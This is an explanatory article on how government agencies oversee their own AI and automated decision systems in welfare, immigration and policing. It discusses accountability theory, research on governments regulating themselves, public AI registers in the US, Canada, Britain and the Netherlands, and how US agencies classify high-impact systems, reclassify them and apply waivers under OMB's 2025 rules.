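# How government agencies supervise their own use of AI in welfare, immigration and policing

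## What it means for an agency to supervise its own AI

Public agencies use AI to help decide whom to pay, investigate, admit to a country or stop in the street. Many of them also write the rules for that use, apply the rules to themselves and decide when to make exceptions. Suppose a benefits office buys a model to detect fraud. The office classifies the model's risk and assesses how it may affect claimants, and one of its own managers signs the assessment. If a claimant complains that the model picked her out for no reason, the same office handles the complaint. This oversight can fail even if everyone involved is honest. The office wanted the model, paid for it and promised savings from it, so whoever reviews it there has a reason to keep it running.

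The benefits office is a deploying agency, meaning a public body that uses the system in its own work. A supervising body is any body that checks that use and can demand answers about it. It may be inside the deploying agency, elsewhere in the executive, or outside the executive. In the example, the benefits office is also the supervising body.

### What the software does

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or helps an official make one. Some of these systems follow fixed rules. For example, a programmer writes a rule that stops payments when declared income passes a limit, and the software applies it every time. The rule may misstate the law, or the income data may be wrong, but someone who reads the rule has a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

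Developers build a learned model by giving it thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes. The resulting model has no explicit rule that someone could read. If investigators spent years looking mainly at one neighbourhood, the model will probably learn that focus from their cases.

Agencies often use such models for risk scoring, or ranking people or cases by their estimated likelihood of fraud, error, absconding or offending. Fixed rules can also produce a score by adding up points. Officials then choose a cut-off and investigate everyone above it. People whom the system flags wrongly are called false positives, and there can be many of them when the thing officials are looking for is rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of the fraudulent claims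 and flags 5% of the honest ones will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. About 85% of the flagged claims are honest, yet the seller can truthfully say that the model classifies about 95% of all claims correctly.

A higher cut-off flags fewer honest claimants but misses more fraud, and no setting avoids this trade-off. The office that picks the cut-off can report the fraud it finds as a success, while the errors harm the 4,950 honest claimants who are wrongly flagged. This is the basic reason it matters who else has a say in setting the cut-off.

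### Actor and forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability narrowly enough to test whether an arrangement qualifies. An actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum must be able to question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. He insisted, however, that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.

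The definition excludes some practices that often pass for accountability. Publishing a list of systems gives a forum material to work with, but Bovens does not consider transparency alone sufficient, because no particular body has to examine what an agency publishes. He also treats accountability as a review of past conduct. By that reasoning, an assessment that an agency completes before switching a system on is a form of control, possibly a good one. It becomes accountability only if somebody can later hold the agency to what it wrote.

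When the benefits office fills both roles, information flows well enough, since the office knows more about its model than any outsider. Explanations become less thorough, because colleagues share the assumptions that most need explaining. Questioning depends on junior staff being willing to embarrass senior staff. Anyone who judges the model unsafe must then account for the missing savings. The office as a whole faces no consequences, because it cannot fine itself and it alone decides whether to stop using its system.

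Internal supervision still has some value. Bovens points out that middle managers in a hierarchy are both actor and forum, because they answer to those above them and call those below them to account. A director can hold a programme manager responsible for a bad model, but the arrangement includes no one who can hold the director responsible.

So the useful question is how far the forum stands from the actor. There are roughly five positions it can occupy:

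1. The programme office that runs the system also checks it. Actor and forum are the same people.
2. An officer for the whole agency checks it. This person did not build the system but answers to the same agency head, and in the United States often has the job of promoting AI as well.
3. A central executive department, such as a budget office, sets rules for all agencies and collects their reports. It stands outside the agency but serves the same government, which may want the same savings.
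4. An inspectorate or auditor examines the agency and reports on it. Such bodies usually cannot enforce their recommendations, and so they rely on parliament to press the minister, who in turn presses the agency.
5. An independent regulator or a court can issue a binding order, and some regulators can fine public bodies.

In practice, the work is spread across several of these. In the US federal government, according to Clara Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), the Office of Management and Budget sets policy centrally, and agencies review their own high-impact systems, using an internal reviewer who did not help develop the system. An agency's Chief AI Officer can also waive a required safeguard for a system. The Office of Management and Budget tracks these waivers, but the agency makes the decisions about individual systems.

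Hood and Scott (2000), in *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age*, count this kind of supervision as regulation only when one organisation tries to shape another's behaviour, has an official mandate to do so, and acts at arm's length, without the power to give the other day-to-day orders or move its staff around. Programme offices fail this test, and agency-wide officers mostly fail it too because they work within the same chain of command, so their supervision is better understood as management.

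### Older evidence on governments regulating governments

Having a separate agency do the supervising does not settle the matter. In *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal (1977) examined cases where a public purpose requires one agency to change the behaviour of another. They were pessimistic, concluding that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." Regulators of government mostly lack the power to prosecute, and the agencies they oversee have friends in the legislature, the courts and interest groups. Those agencies can seek an exemption with little effort and a good chance of getting it.

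The standard illustration is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development corporation that resisted environmental law while building the Tellico Dam. After losing before administrators and in court, it obtained an exemption from Congress. Hood and Scott called the 1977 essay valuable but sketchy, and noted that some regulators of government can prosecute while some regulators of business cannot. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, thought the question had become more pressing as governments came to rely on contractors and quasi-public bodies, which is clearly relevant to agencies that buy their models from vendors.

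Governments kept regulating themselves, whether or not it was likely to work. Christopher Hood and four colleagues spent two years studying the British case for *Regulation inside government* (1999). Paul Gosling reported in *Finance: Time to rein in the watchdogs* (1997) that they had counted 134 separate regulators of the public sector, with 14,000 staff and running costs of £766 million a year. In an earlier article from the project, *Regulation Inside Government* (1998), Hood, James and colleagues judged this regulation comparable in scale to the regulation of business. It had grown sharply over two decades in which public bodies in general shrank. Oliver James, one of the team, told Gosling that the regulators' own performance was "subject to less evaluation" than that of the bodies they oversaw.

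The book also compared formal oversight with three other ways of controlling officials: competition between units, pressure from peers, and "contrived randomness", such as rotating staff unpredictably. It concluded that British government used none of the four to its full potential. Most rules for public-sector AI rely on formal oversight.

David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro ran the first large statistical test in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). They predicted that public bodies would break rules more often than private firms and that regulators would punish them less. In their theory, a private firm that must install a filter can pass the expense on to its customers, whereas a public agency has to persuade politicians to fund it. A firm caught breaking the rules may also lose market share to competitors, which a public agency rarely has. They also argue that regulators have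 reasons to be lenient with public bodies, which are more likely to get a penalty overturned and may provide services the regulator depends on. A fine also takes money from the public whom the regulator serves.

To test this, the study compared public and private organisations doing the same job under the same American environmental laws. The air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, of which 11% and 18% respectively were publicly owned. The drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities serving at least 10,000 people each from 2010 to 2013, of which 89% were public. The regressions controlled for factors such as size, past violations, local poverty and unemployment, state and year.

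| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Air: out of compliance during the year | about 9% more likely | Yes |
| Air: "high-priority violator" status | about 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water: monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Air: any punitive measure after a violation | about 1% less likely | No |
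| Air: a fine after a violation | about 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages for air compliance are relative, and each corresponds to a gap of only about one percentage point. That gap lost statistical significance when Konisky and Teodoro pooled all types of air-polluting facility instead of comparing facilities of the same type. The results on water violations look more robust. The claim that regulators are more lenient with public bodies is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, since only one of the three results behind it is significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gap in water enforcement should still count because their data cover nearly every regulated facility, but that seems a generous reading of a result with a p-value of 0.18.

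The data also don't show motives. Politics may explain the gaps, or public utilities may have harder jobs. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, found signs that factors beyond managers' control affect violations at publicly owned treatment works.

The study applies to AI only by analogy, because its regulators were separate bodies with legal power to fine, not agencies supervising themselves. If even those regulators hesitate to act against public bodies that break the rules, an AI officer who works close to the programme team has still less reason to be strict. But the study does not compare outside regulation with self-supervision, so it does not measure how much an agency's clients gain when an outsider takes over supervision.

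### The case for keeping supervision inside, and the case against

The people who run a benefits system know its law, data and quirks, while an outsider may take a year to learn where to look. Hood and Scott cite the old saying that former poachers make the best gamekeepers. Langevin criticizes how unevenly US agencies apply their rules, but accepts that clinical and policing tools carry different risks and that agencies need room to judge them in context.

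Each outside approval also delays a system that may get money to people faster or, in the case of one US veterans' programme, identify patients at risk of suicide. Agencies also have to pay to comply with oversight. The British researchers found that local authorities spent about as much on complying with their auditors as the audits cost.

Secrecy matters in some fields, because fraudsters who learn which signals raise a risk score will avoid them, and police and border agencies hold intelligence that they cannot share widely. Finally, in parliamentary systems a minister already answers to parliament for everything the department does. An outside regulator with a veto makes that accountability less clear, because voters cannot remove a regulator as they can a minister.

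Some research supports this side. Christopher Carrigan, who studied American regulators including those overseeing offshore oil before the Gulf spill, argues that giving a regulator a competing mission can sometimes work better than splitting the two apart. But his regulators were policing oil companies, not themselves. The economics paper *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, describes a dilemma in which internal overseers tend to be biased against the members of the public officials deal with, while external ones can make officials so worried about an investigation that they do their work badly. For example, a fraud team might stop opening difficult files for fear of the inspector, which would not make it fairer.

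An agency that knows a system well may still be unwilling to find fault with it, and closeness tends to increase that knowledge while reducing the willingness to criticize. Hood and Scott draw on the sociologist Donald Black's idea of relational distance, which holds that regulators treat the regulated more informally and sympathetically when they are socially or professionally close to them. An outside body can also hire insiders. The British study found regulators with an outsider at the top and former practitioners beneath, an arrangement that provides at least some of the expertise without the loyalty.

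The argument from speed covers delays to the agency but not to the claimant. A wrongly flagged family may wait months for its money while the office that flagged it loses nothing. Secrecy is a reason to keep a model's details from the public, but not from a court or an auditor with the right clearance. Ministerial responsibility is the most serious of the four arguments, but sometimes the minister ordered the savings the model is meant to produce. It also depends on the minister finding out what went wrong, and what a minister knows about a model comes largely from the department that runs it. Bovens describes the difficulty as the problem of many hands, in which so many people shape a decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. Using a model adds the vendor that sold it, the analysts who tuned it and the caseworkers who apply it.

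On balance, the arguments for self-supervision support doing the first check inside the agency, where the knowledge is, but they give much weaker support for having no outside check afterwards. Under a compromise called enforced self-regulation, agencies write their own rules and a regulator imposes escalating penalties only on those that fail. This works only if the threat is credible, so political lobbying must not be able to stop the escalation. Hood and Scott reported that the necessary conditions were absent in their studies of Britain and the European Union.

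### How many states have rules for their own AI

Most countries have yet to reach the point of choosing between these designs. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), researchers in 135 countries recorded which AI policies existed between November 2023 and September 2025 and whether governments were acting on them. Governments' own use of AI in public services scored lowest of the five areas. On average, 31% of countries had a policy on a given topic in that area, compared with 42% across all areas. 26% had a policy on fair and accountable purchasing of AI by public bodies. 18% required government to disclose the algorithmic systems it uses, the lowest figure in the index, although 58% had some general policy on AI transparency.

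Adams and colleagues see this as an asymmetry in which states regulate AI in the market but exempt their own exercise of power. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted countries. For general transparency, they accepted EU-wide law as evidence for EU members, which added 21 countries, but for disclosure of government systems, each country needed its own framework. Excluding all 21 still leaves general transparency at about 42%, more than double the figure for disclosure. The index also counts non-binding policies, so the share of countries with enforceable rules must be the same or lower.

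Adams and colleagues found independent oversight bodies putting AI policies into practice in only 28 countries. In 35 countries, they found credible evidence that the government itself had used AI in ways they class as an unacceptable risk, and more than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The 35 include Canada, Germany and the Netherlands as well as Belarus and Myanmar. The researchers caution that open countries may appear on the list partly because journalists and campaigners there can find out which AI systems the state uses.

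## Listing the AI systems that agencies use

Every later step of supervision depends on a list of systems. Someone has to know that a fraud model exists before they can classify it, test it or switch it off, and auditors need a list from which to choose the systems they examine. Some governments therefore publish an AI inventory, or register, describing the AI they use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three of them had a mandatory list of uses, and another ten had lists to which agencies could contribute voluntarily.

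In the United States and Britain, each agency writes the list entries for the AI systems it uses. The office that runs a system therefore has a lot of influence over whether the system is listed and how it is described.

### What an American entry contains

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions that federal agencies answer about their AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required every federal agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to submit a list of its AI systems by 22 December 2025 and post a public version by 28 January 2026. The list covers AI at every stage from development to retirement, whether the agency built it or bought it. Agencies leave out AI inside national security systems and most research AI, but they must include research AI that already influences decisions about individuals.

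Each entry gives the system's name, the responsible bureau, the problem it addresses, its outputs, its vendor and the data it relies on. The agency also states whether the system uses personal information and whether it is high-impact, meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. For high-impact systems in full use, the agency must answer nine more questions on topics such as testing, independent review, operator training and appeals. The agency therefore has to answer the questions most important to a wrongly flagged person only if it classifies the system as high-impact, and it can change that classification from year to year.

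Agencies report each of 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as summarizing long documents, with a single yes or no for the whole agency, unless a particular use is high-impact. They may keep a system off the public list where disclosure law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed an early round of these lists in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The audit covered 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of the 20 lists had missing or wrong data, and two included software that the agencies later decided was not AI. Homeland Security responded to the audit with its 2023 list, but GAO still found gaps in it. The auditors checked the lists against the reporting rules, which works better for finding blank fields than for finding systems that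 agencies left out.

### Three releases of the American inventory

In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) followed individual systems through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. The public files grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611. These counts don't reliably measure how fast AI use grew. GAO had already counted about 1,200 uses for fiscal year 2022, so some of the later growth is probably fuller reporting.

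Following a system from year to year was hard because the releases share no permanent identifiers. The 2024 file has no ID column, and 704 entries in the 2025 file have no ID. OMB's guidance lets agencies delete that column from their public lists. The researchers first linked entries if their identifiers or titles were identical, or if one title began with the other. For the rest, they used a program to score every possible pair by how similar the titles, descriptions and bureaus were, and to pick the best candidate match for each entry. The lead author then checked the high-scoring pairs and rejected false matches, such as a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" paired with a "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

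Comparing the releases produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025 but found only 150 systems in all three. An entry without a match may describe a new system, one the agency has stopped using, or one it has renamed.

The number of fields in each entry also changed, from 10 in 2023 to 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. For 2025, OMB added a question about training the people who operate high-impact systems. It dropped questions about whether a system could act without direct human involvement, how the agency notified people, what it did about disparities between demographic groups and whether people could opt out. It also stopped asking whether documentation was available for review. In 2024, agencies had reported complete documentation for 17.2% of entries.

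Das and colleagues compared answers from 2024 and 2025 only where the rules required an answer in both years, because otherwise a blank might mean only that the question no longer applied.

| Question | Matched systems that had to answer in both years | Answers gained | Gained at Justice | Answers lost | Lost at Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data does it use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
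| Does it use personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have a security authorization? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

On the four questions the study highlights, the Justice Department supplied 89% of the new answers, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared. Whether the public learned more or less about a system depended mostly on which department ran it.

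Veterans Affairs answered questions about its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail in 2024 but left them blank in 2025. Its 2024 answers described the data behind the score, including patients' medical conditions, laboratory results and social history, and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as inputs.

Homeland Security rewrote its answers about the Hurricane Score, which could lead to stricter or looser requirements for the person scored. In 2024 the department listed false positives and bias as risks and said there was a process for contesting the result. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives, no longer listed country of origin among the inputs and said the law did not allow an appeal. It did not explain any of these changes and retired the system in July 2026.

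A blank answer can be temporary. Veterans Affairs completed its risk-management answers for most systems after an April 2026 deadline, but a reader of OMB's consolidated file cannot tell whether a blank will be filled in later. The study also has little data on the most important safeguards. Only 26 matched systems had to answer the question about impact assessments in both years, and nine of those had an answer in the first year but not in the second.

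### Canada's first register

Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. About 44% of the systems were in development and 39% were in production. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

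Government employees are the intended users of 86% of the systems. The study describes these as internal tools for efficiency, which is true of the many chatbots and drafting aids. But the figure is based on who uses a system, not whom it affects, so a tool that ranks travellers for a border officer would also count as internal.

The border agency's Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, or whether a flag is advice or requires them to screen someone. The study found the same gap throughout the register. Departments described what their software could do and how much time it would save, but rarely how staff learn to interpret an output, recognize a failure or overrule the system.

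The form may be part of the explanation. It has fields for users, status, capabilities, data, results and vendors, but none of the fields the study lists covers training or discretion. The government called this release a minimum viable product and plans a second release by the end of 2026.

A better form would not help if an agency leaves a system out of the register. Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear in the register under that name, despite years of public concern about it. The department may have left it out or described it as something else, and applicants cannot tell which.

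### British, Dutch and Californian lists

Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in and publish. It was voluntary from 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to tools in pilot or full use that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly. The mandate does not cover police forces or local councils, though the government recommends that they publish records too. Departments may withhold any information they could refuse to release under freedom of information law.

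Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found that Britain's register of the state's own AI systems has no external verification, no penalty for failing to publish and no deadline for updates. Each organisation decides when a change is big enough to report. The paper compares this with China's stricter regime, which applies to private companies. Companies there must register public-facing AI services before launch and risk fines or removal if they don't.

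Pi and colleagues show how an unchecked record can go out of date. In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published an entry for a tool that grades the risk of future domestic abuse. In it, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the police had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry, and the researchers learned only from other sources that the project was on hold.

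According to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025), the government's digital spending rules now require departments to follow the transparency standard. This at least gives the officials who approve spending an occasion to ask for the transparency record.

The Dutch register had 1,507 entries when Das and Guha collected their data in mid-2026, compared with 133 in Britain's. About 91% of the Dutch entries describe systems in operation, and the form has fields for risks and legal basis, which few countries' forms include. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* notes that Dutch law gives the public a right to government information, including on algorithmic decision-making, but Pi and colleagues class the register itself as voluntary. Earlier research on Dutch organisations found that they disclosed selectively and managed their entries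 very unevenly.

Das and Guha also compared the Dutch register with a separate European collection of public-sector technology projects. They could match only nine of the collection's 168 Dutch AI records to the register. Differences in naming and definition may hide other matches, so the remaining 159 aren't necessarily missing from the register, but the register can't be treated as complete.

A long form does not guarantee full disclosure. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 topics that Das and Guha looked for, but agencies filled in only 54.9% of the fields on average. Argentina's inventory has every field filled in but covers only five topics. Das and Guha found that only the American form covers appeals, and only the American and Dutch forms cover risks. Their counts may not be fully reliable, because Pi and colleagues found information on risk mitigation in British records too.

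In California's 2025 return, state agencies reported no high-risk systems, which is an extreme case of what self-reporting can produce. The agencies may have no such systems, or each may have judged that its own systems did not meet the definition. An outsider cannot tell which from the return alone, and it contains no entries to question.

### How definitions decide what goes on the list

Suppose a welfare agency writes a program to find overpayments. The program takes each person's annual income from tax records, divides it by 26 and treats the result as their income in every fortnight. If a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, her annual income is $13,000. The program calculates that she earned $500 in each fortnight on benefits and sends her a bill. It uses no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a calculation of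 this kind.

This program would not go on the list in the United States. OMB tells agencies to interpret "AI" using its memorandum M-25-21, which excludes software whose behaviour depends only on rules written by people. The exclusion applies no matter how many people the software bills, and even if its rule is wrong. An agency could therefore take a system off its inventory by replacing a learned model with a crude formula, even if the formula did more harm.

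Canada's rules cover systems based on the decisions they affect rather than the technology they use. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to assess and publish information about systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases coverage on whether a system assists or replaces human judgement, and simple rule-based software can qualify. But the government exempts systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria set in legislation, such as a minimum age of 18.

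The debt calculator is therefore a borderline case in Canada. If a statute prescribes the averaging, the program only applies the law and is exempt. If officials invented the averaging to avoid examining payslips, the program replaces a caseworker's judgement and the directive should apply. The second reading seems better here, since the formula assumes something about the woman's earnings that a caseworker would have checked. However, a department convinced that its formula just applies the law would treat the program as exempt, and might never tell anyone that it had considered the question.

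The calculator could also be exempt for reasons unrelated to its design. The directive does not apply to systems that predate April 2020 unless the department has significantly modified them, and the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt by statute. The AI register has a different scope and includes a fraud-detection system from that agency.

British policy covers tools that use "complex algorithms", a phrase that could exclude tools based on simple division. But about 10% of the records that Pi and colleagues examined describe rule-based classification systems, so departments do sometimes report simple tools.

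### Checks an outsider can run

Contracts can reveal systems that agencies left out of their inventories. A journalist can search public spending records for purchases of scoring, matching or facial recognition software, then look for the vendor in the inventory. American entries included contract numbers in 2024 but only vendor names in 2025, so the 2025 entries are harder to match to particular purchases. A contract without an entry is worth asking about, but it doesn't prove concealment, since the agency may have shelved the product or listed it under another name.

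Privacy notices help to test whether an inventory entry is accurate. American agencies publish notices about the personal records they keep, and an entry should link to the system's privacy impact assessment if there is a public one. Emma Lurie and colleagues compared the inventory with federal notices about systems of records and federal requests to collect information from the public. They found the matching difficult because an entry in one set may cover several systems in another. Some contradictions, however, are visible within a single entry. In its 2024 entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, Veterans Affairs listed patients' laboratory results and medical histories but stated that the system involved no personally identifiable information. There may be a technical explanation, and a privacy notice would be the obvious place to look for it.

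Readers can see what has changed by comparing an inventory with earlier releases, if someone kept copies. Under OMB's rules, an agency that stops using a system must list it as retired in the next inventory before dropping it. If a system disappears without a retired entry, the agency may have renamed it, merged it with another or decided that it no longer met the criteria for inclusion, and readers can ask the agency which. If the system is still listed but an answer is missing, readers can check whether the new form still includes the question and whether the system's category still requires a response. If both are true, the agency should still provide a public answer.

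## Deciding which systems need safeguards in the United States

After a US agency lists an AI system, it decides whether the system is high-impact. Most of the federal safeguards apply only to high-impact systems. The current rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21, which took effect on 3 April 2025. It replaced the Biden administration's version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. OMB notes that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a wrongly flagged claimant would have to sue under some other law.

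### The "principal basis" test

Under OMB's test, an AI system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that bind people legally or have a significant effect on their lives, for example on their privacy, housing, credit, jobs, health or access to government services. Because OMB wrote "a" and not "the", the output only has to be one of the principal bases for the decision.

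Suppose a benefits office uses one model to sort incoming letters by topic and another to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. A misfiled letter may cause a delay, but a clerk still reads it and decides what to do. The fraud model's output is the main reason a claimant is investigated, so that model should count as high-impact.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include detecting benefit fraud, deciding eligibility for benefits, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, and screening job applicants. For law enforcement, the list covers facial recognition, social media monitoring and tracking private vehicles over time in public places. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular system, and the 2025 memorandum made this easier.

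| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| When the presumption applies | The AI controls or significantly influences a listed kind of decision | The AI is a principal basis for a listed kind of decision |
| Who can rebut it | The Chief AI Officer personally, after a risk assessment of the specific system | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
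| When OMB receives the reasons | Within 30 days | On request |
| Testing for disparities between demographic groups | Required if the system affects rights | No separate requirement |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required if the system affects rights | No requirement |
| Letting people opt out | Required where practicable, except in fraud and criminal investigations | Only in pilots, when possible |

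The change in the first row matters because a presumption is meant to settle doubtful cases until someone shows otherwise. Under the 2024 wording, a tool that significantly influenced arrests was on the list, and an agency that thought it didn't belong there had to explain why. Under the 2025 wording, the presumption covers only tools that are already a principal basis for a decision, so an agency must first answer the question the presumption should help to settle. Read literally, the presumption adds almost nothing to the definition. In practice, agencies still use the list as a starting point and explain at least some of their exceptions.

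### Seven practices and a signature

For a high-impact system, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results;
2. complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights;
3. monitor the system for faults and harm once it is in use;
4. train its operators to interpret the output and act on it;
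5. provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

The internal reviewer, who must not have helped develop the system, checks the impact assessment for concerns or gaps, and the agency passes any comments to the official who will accept the risk. The reviewer only has to point out problems and cannot block the system. Under the 2024 memorandum, reviewers also worked inside the agency, but they had to confirm that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

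The official who accepts the risk then signs the assessment. OMB wants this decision made at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably by someone accountable for the results the AI is meant to achieve. In the benefits office, this would probably be the manager of the fraud programme. Naming her is useful because an investigator can later ask her what she knew, but her savings target depends on the model, which may give her a reason to accept the risk.

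### Reclassification, pilots and waivers

An agency can lawfully use a system without following some or all of the seven practices. It can decide that the system is not high-impact, in which case none of the practices are required. It can also run the system as a pilot of limited scale and duration if its Chief AI Officer certifies the pilot, but it must still apply the practices "where practicable".

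The third option is a waiver. The Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement for a specific system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. The waiver does not need OMB's approval.

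Under the 2024 memorandum, an agency that couldn't meet the deadline for a particular system could also get up to a year more, but only with OMB's approval. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) reported receiving some short extensions. The 2025 memorandum has no provision for extensions.

A waiver takes more work than reclassifying a system and leaves more records, so agencies have reason to reclassify when they can. That may be why reporters have found hardly any waivers.

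The Chief AI Officer is involved in all three exits. The officer must promote AI across the agency, oversee compliance with the risk rules and set up the process for classifying systems. MeriTalk (2025) quoted a White House fact sheet that described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than people "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The earlier memo, M-24-10, also required them to advocate for AI, oversee compliance and decide on waivers. In Bovens's terms, an official who champions a system and then excuses it from a safeguard is both actor and forum.

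### What happened to systems rated under the old rules

The change of memorandum let researchers see how agencies treated the same systems under a new label. In the inventories compared in the previous section, Das and colleagues found 272 matched uses that agencies had rated as affecting rights or safety in 2024. In 2025, agencies rated 228 of them (84%) high-impact, placed 16 in a category called "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", and rated the other 28 simply not high-impact.

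Most systems kept an equivalent rating, which is evidence against the idea that agencies used the new memorandum to empty the category. Some of the 44 downgrades may also be correct, since agencies may have rated some systems too cautiously in 2024.

An outsider can rarely tell which of these classifications are correct. The inventory form required agencies to give a written reason for putting a system in the "presumed but not" category, but not for moving it straight to "not high-impact". Agencies gave no explanation for 18 of the 28 systems they moved straight there, including all of those at Veterans Affairs.

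The reasons agencies gave were often generic. In the full 2025 inventory, 109 of the 110 entries in the "presumed but not" category included a justification, but there were only 69 different texts among them. All 32 Justice Department entries used the same sentence, which began "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis" and then repeated the rest of OMB's definition. The department had rated one of the 32, LexisNexis Accurint, as affecting rights in 2024, yet it described the system's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025.

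In some entries, the Energy Department postponed the question because the system was still in development, which seems reasonable if someone returns to it. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of Homeland Security, at least gave a reason that concerns the system itself, arguing that its facial matching for airline check-in was optional for travellers.

Two offices can also reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice under the Justice Department in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

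### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to document the seven practices for their high-impact systems and then had to "safely discontinue" any system that fell short. In the consolidated 2025 inventory, Das and colleagues found that agencies had established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses and gave no answer about potential impacts for 44.9%. Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 missing answers.

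For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the replies with the updated inventories.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
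| Veterans Affairs | Completed nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. Retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Said it had decommissioned no uses, but its inventory listed one high-impact use as retired. Its other two had no information about an appeal process |
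| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system. Its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not needed to end any use, but did not rate its uses by risk |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
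| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update and did not reply |

The most encouraging improvement is at Veterans Affairs, which had left more safeguard answers blank than any other department. Its 90 uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. A completed answer doesn't prove that the department did the work, but it gives an inspector a specific claim to check. NASA said it had removed uses that fell short, and the State Department's inventory listed one as retired, so the deadline probably had some effect.

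The Energy Department's reclassifications are easier to defend than they first look, because both systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The department also had one of the few waivers, which its Chief AI Officer issued to exempt a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The tool did not need a waiver, because the department did not rate it high-impact.

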